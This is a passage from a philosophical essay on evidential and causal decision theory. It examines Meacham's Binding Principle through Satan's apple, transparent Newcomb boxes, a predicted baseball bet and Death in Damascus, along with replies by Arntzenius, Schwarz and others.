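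The argument requires Eve to think that her choice about one piece makes no difference to her other choices. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, need only rule out causal influence. They concede that an EDT agent might refuse a piece because refusing would be evidence of other refusals. An EDT agent is certain to fall into Satan's trap only if her choices also provide no evidence about one another, and Meacham stipulates that they don't.

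If Eve can bind herself, she can commit to taking some finite number of pieces. No number is best, because one more piece would always be better. Meacham therefore lets the theory permit any option that comes close enough to the limit. Twenty pieces bring her within a millionth of the whole apple's value.

The binding has to be extremely reliable. Jamie Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that tiny independent chances of a lapse can ruin Eve's plan. If she had even a one in ten million chance of accepting each later piece, she would be practically certain to accept infinitely many. A slightly unreliable way of binding herself would therefore be useless to Eve, although a slightly unreliable lock on the concertgoer's ticket would have worked nearly as well as a perfect one.

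Arntzenius and colleagues say that once Eve has bound herself, she "will have no future decisions". If she can't bind herself and takes every piece, they hold that she is still perfectly rational and is being punished for lacking an ability. Meacham draws from this what he calls the Binding Principle, that an implausible result does not count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. The three authors confirmed to him that they held this position.

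Elga pointed out that the principle needs a restriction. A theory could tell people to maximise expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimise it if they can't. It would give terrible advice only to people who can't bind themselves, but nobody would excuse it for that reason. Meacham suggests applying the principle only to theories whose recommendations depend only on the agent's present beliefs, utilities and available actions.

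### If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?

The Binding Principle matters to EDT because of an argument EDT's supporters often use. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box usually leave with a million dollars and people who take both usually leave with a thousand, and everyone can foresee this. Gibbard and Harper imagined the winners asking a causal decision theorist, "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?"

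Causal decision theorists usually answer that the predictor rewards irrational people, so being rich doesn't show that someone chose rationally. Meacham finds this unsatisfying because it shows only that their position is consistent. A better reply is that EDT has the same problem. With transparent boxes, EDT agents are poor, and people who would take the first box whatever they saw are rich. Arntzenius calls these rich people insane and sees no reason to think them more rational than anyone else. In the baseball case, causal decision theorists themselves do better than EDT agents. They keep betting on the Yankees because the announcement has no effect on the game.

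Arntzenius has to assume that the causal bettor has no opinion about which bet he will place. If the bettor were sure he would back the Yankees and were then told that he would lose, he would conclude that the Red Sox were going to win and would want to change his bet.

Under the Binding Principle, neither case is a problem for EDT, since an EDT agent who can bind herself takes the million and bets on the Yankees. Newcomb's problem still counts against causal decision theory. If the predictor filled the boxes before the agent was born, an agent who follows causal decision theory sees no point in binding herself to take one box, since nothing she does can affect the prediction. Three causal decision theorists proposed the principle, but it strengthens a well-known argument for EDT and undermines an example that one of them later used against EDT.

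Meacham considers whether an opponent could block this reply by giving an EDT agent her evidence too early. Suppose she has known what the boxes contain from the start of her life, so she never had a chance to bind herself before knowing. She will take both boxes and be poor. But she never expected to become rich by taking one, and the argument from riches works only against people who could see in advance that they would do better by choosing differently.

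Another defense of EDT doesn't mention binding. According to *Why ain'cha rich?*, a post on Schwarz's blog, the philosopher Arif Ahmed thinks we should ask what the agent can foresee with the evidence she has when she chooses. Once Mary hears that she will win, she can foresee that backing the Red Sox will bring her $2 and backing the Yankees only $1, so she does not take an option that is foreseeably worse. *Why ain'cha rich?* objects that this defense assumes what it is supposed to prove, because comparing options by their expected payoffs given the agent's evidence and her act is just what EDT does.

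The post argues that all such comparisons beg the question, because they depend on when two people count as facing the same choice. It gives the example of a host who offers supporters of causal decision theory a five-star menu and supporters of EDT a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The quality of their dinners is no evidence about who chooses well. Ahmed groups people by what they know when they choose, whereas the post groups them by the facts they cannot control, such as what is already in the box. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Erica thinks that riches are evidence of rationality if people face the same choice repeatedly and always choose the same way. Chloe objects that Erica is comparing people who had different opportunities.

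*Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012) goes further in EDT's defence, arguing that the baseball example is subtly incoherent. If either this objection or Ahmed's is sound, Mary's losses are not evidence against EDT, and her inability to bind herself is irrelevant. A defender who relies on the post's more general doubts must also give up the argument from riches in Newcomb's problem.

### Whether EDT would choose itself

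A theory of choice can also be applied to the question of which theory to follow. The philosopher Brian Skyrms calls a theory self-recommending if it endorses itself when applied this way. In Meacham's more exact version, we rank all the complete strategies an agent might follow, given her beliefs and utilities, and check whether behaving as the theory prescribes is among the best.

This is too much to ask in every situation. If a woman knows how a coin landed but will have forgotten by the time she can bet on it, a strategy of always betting on the side that came up beats anything she could do by following EDT. If she expects to start caring only about money, she will not now approve of her later choices. An alcoholic may rank going to a bar and not drinking above staying at home, although under EDT she should stay at home because she would probably drink if she went. Meacham therefore considers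 only people who update correctly, keep the same utilities and are almost sure they will follow the theory.

EDT still fails, because an agent who uses it to rank strategies before seeing the boxes will rank always taking only the first box far above behaving like an EDT agent. Causal decision theory fails in the same way with Satan's apple, where it ranks stopping after a hundred pieces far above what its followers would do.

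If the agent can bind herself, this criticism no longer applies. She binds herself to the strategy she ranks highest, and no other theory would have led her to one she likes better. But for binding to make EDT self-recommending, her later behaviour must also count as following EDT. On the unrestricted reading, the woman who has bound herself to leave $1,000 in a transparent box still violates the theory when she leaves it. EDT would then recommend a strategy that its followers could carry out only by breaking its rules.

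### The coin in Damascus

Meacham's objection to the Binding Principle starts from a different problem, Death in Damascus. A man knows that Death has an appointment with him tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death chose the city weeks ago by predicting where he would be. If he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death will be there and that he should have chosen Damascus, and the reverse is true if he decides on Damascus. Under causal decision theory, he will regret either decision as soon as he makes it.

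In a longer version of the story, the man is an hour's walk from either city with five hours left until nightfall, when jackals will eat anyone still in the desert. He sets out for one city, becomes convinced that Death must be there, turns back, and wastes four hours before he has to hurry to the nearer one. The Binding Principle excuses causal decision theory for this, because a man who could bind himself would pick a city and keep walking.

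Some defenders of causal decision theory reply to the original problem by allowing the man mixed acts, in which he sets the probabilities of his actions and chance determines which one he performs. If he chooses a city by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, he has an even chance of survival and no reason to prefer the other city. Meacham replies that this is a different problem, because the man now has infinitely many options instead of two, and a 50% chance of living instead of almost none. Such a coin would obviously be useful, but so would omniscience, and nobody excuses a theory's bad advice on the ground that it applies only to people who aren't omniscient.

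Arntzenius says much the same about randomising devices. People hardly ever have one, and if they did, they would face a different decision problem. Meacham applies this reasoning to binding. Pointing out that Mary would have made money if she could have bound herself doesn't answer the objection that EDT costs her $7, because the objection concerns what EDT recommends when she can't.

A more modest principle does seem right to him. If no theory could have avoided some bad result without binding, the result shouldn't count against any theory in particular. A person caught in the rain without an umbrella will get wet whatever theory of choice she follows. But some theories do avoid Mary's losses without binding. One is Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which uses an agent's initial beliefs and utilities to settle what she would have bound herself to do. (Meacham's 2009 draft calls it "committal"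 decision theory.) Its evidential form is a kind of updateless EDT. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the expected results are:

| Agent | Transparent boxes | Ten baseball games |
|---|---|---|
| EDT, bound in advance | $990,000 | +$7 |
| EDT, not bound | $11,000 | −$7 |
| Causal decision theory, not bound | $11,000 | +$7 |
| Cohesive EDT, not bound | $990,000 | +$7 |

The agents in the last three rows have the same actions available, so a missing ability can't explain why Mary does worse than the other two at baseball.

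Meacham counts these results as marks against EDT but doesn't conclude that it is false. Cohesive EDT has marks against it too. It implies that people should leave $1,000 they can plainly see, and that the alcoholic should go to the bar, because the best strategy from the outset is to go there and not drink.

### An excuse for ideal agents

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz is sympathetic to the stronger claim that ideally rational agents would need the ability to bind themselves. He thinks they would also need the ability to randomise, so Meacham's comparison with mixed acts does not trouble him. He attributes the claim about binding to Arntzenius and colleagues, although they say that a person who lacks the ability to bind themselves is no less rational for it.

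I think this is the best defence of the Binding Principle. Theories of choice already idealise agents. EDT assumes that people have coherent probabilities, and we don't blame it when someone loses money because hers are incoherent. If the ideal also includes being able to bind oneself, Mary loses money because she falls short of it, and EDT is no more to blame than it would be if she lost money through bad arithmetic.

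However, people who can't bind themselves still need to know which bet to place, and the defence gives them no reason to think that EDT's answer is right. Even an ideal agent who can bind herself may learn of the predictor too late to want to. If Mary first learns of the predictor by hearing that she will win her next bet, binding herself to the Yankees is worth $1 to her and backing the Red Sox is worth $2, so she doesn't bind herself.

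She could avoid this only if she had already bound herself for problems she had never heard of. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has recommended something like this for Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz doubts that it would leave agents better off in general. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon finds out what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem and puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if she would take both boxes there. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon, so committed one-boxers get $1,000 and committed two-boxers get $1,001,000.

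If a person were certain to meet either Newcomb's predictor or this demon, and both were infallible, committing to one-box would gain her $999,000 if she met the predictor and cost her $1,000,000 if she met the demon. The commitment would pay only if the predictor was at least slightly more likely than the demon. Schwarz thinks neither is more far-fetched than the other. A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that ordinary life often rewards trustworthy people as Newcomb's predictor rewards one-boxers, while people who behave like the demon are rare. An EDT agent can weigh this evidence when she decides whether to bind herself, but a general commitment is a gamble on which predictors she will meet, and an ideal agent can lose that gamble.

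### Clearing the bound agent and clearing the theory

Someone can accept the restricted reading and still reject the Binding Principle. On the restricted reading, an agent who has bound herself need not compare the actions she has foreclosed. The Binding Principle is the further claim that losses suffered only by unbound agents don't count against EDT.

When Meacham models an agent who binds herself about only some of her later choices, he removes the conflicting actions from her options in those choices, but he still counts Mary's losses against EDT. Schwarz agrees that a bound agent merely executes her plan without deciding anything, but he is more sympathetic to the excuse. They disagree about people who haven't bound themselves at all, and the restricted reading changes nothing for such people. Mary can place either bet, so both are options on either reading. Either way, EDT recommends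 backing the Red Sox, and she can expect to lose $7.

The Binding Principle depends on the restricted reading for much of its appeal. Its defenders want to say that EDT serves people well when they can bind themselves. But on the unrestricted reading, the bettor who makes $7 does so by violating EDT ten times, so the profit does little to support the theory.

A defender needs a further premise to get from the restricted reading to the Binding Principle, and Arntzenius and colleagues offer one. They deny that a sequence of choices must meet any standard of rationality beyond those that apply to each choice, so nobody can fault Eve for the outcome if each of her decisions is rational. This fits Satan's apple well, because each additional piece makes her better off however many others she takes, and no single acceptance gets her expelled.

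The premise about sequences helps less in Mary's case, because a policy of betting on the Red Sox, judged before the announcement, loses her 70 cents on average even in a single game. The agent with the transparent boxes makes only one choice. Critics of EDT say that these single choices are mistakes, and a premise about sequences does not address that objection.

A defender can still say that Mary's bet is correct. Once an infallible predictor has told her she will win, she cannot back the Red Sox and lose, just as the homeowner with the letter could not refuse to pay and find her house sound. DiGiovanni would add that average winnings cannot show which theory of choice is right. If these replies succeed, they would vindicate Mary's bet even in a world where nobody could bind herself to anything.
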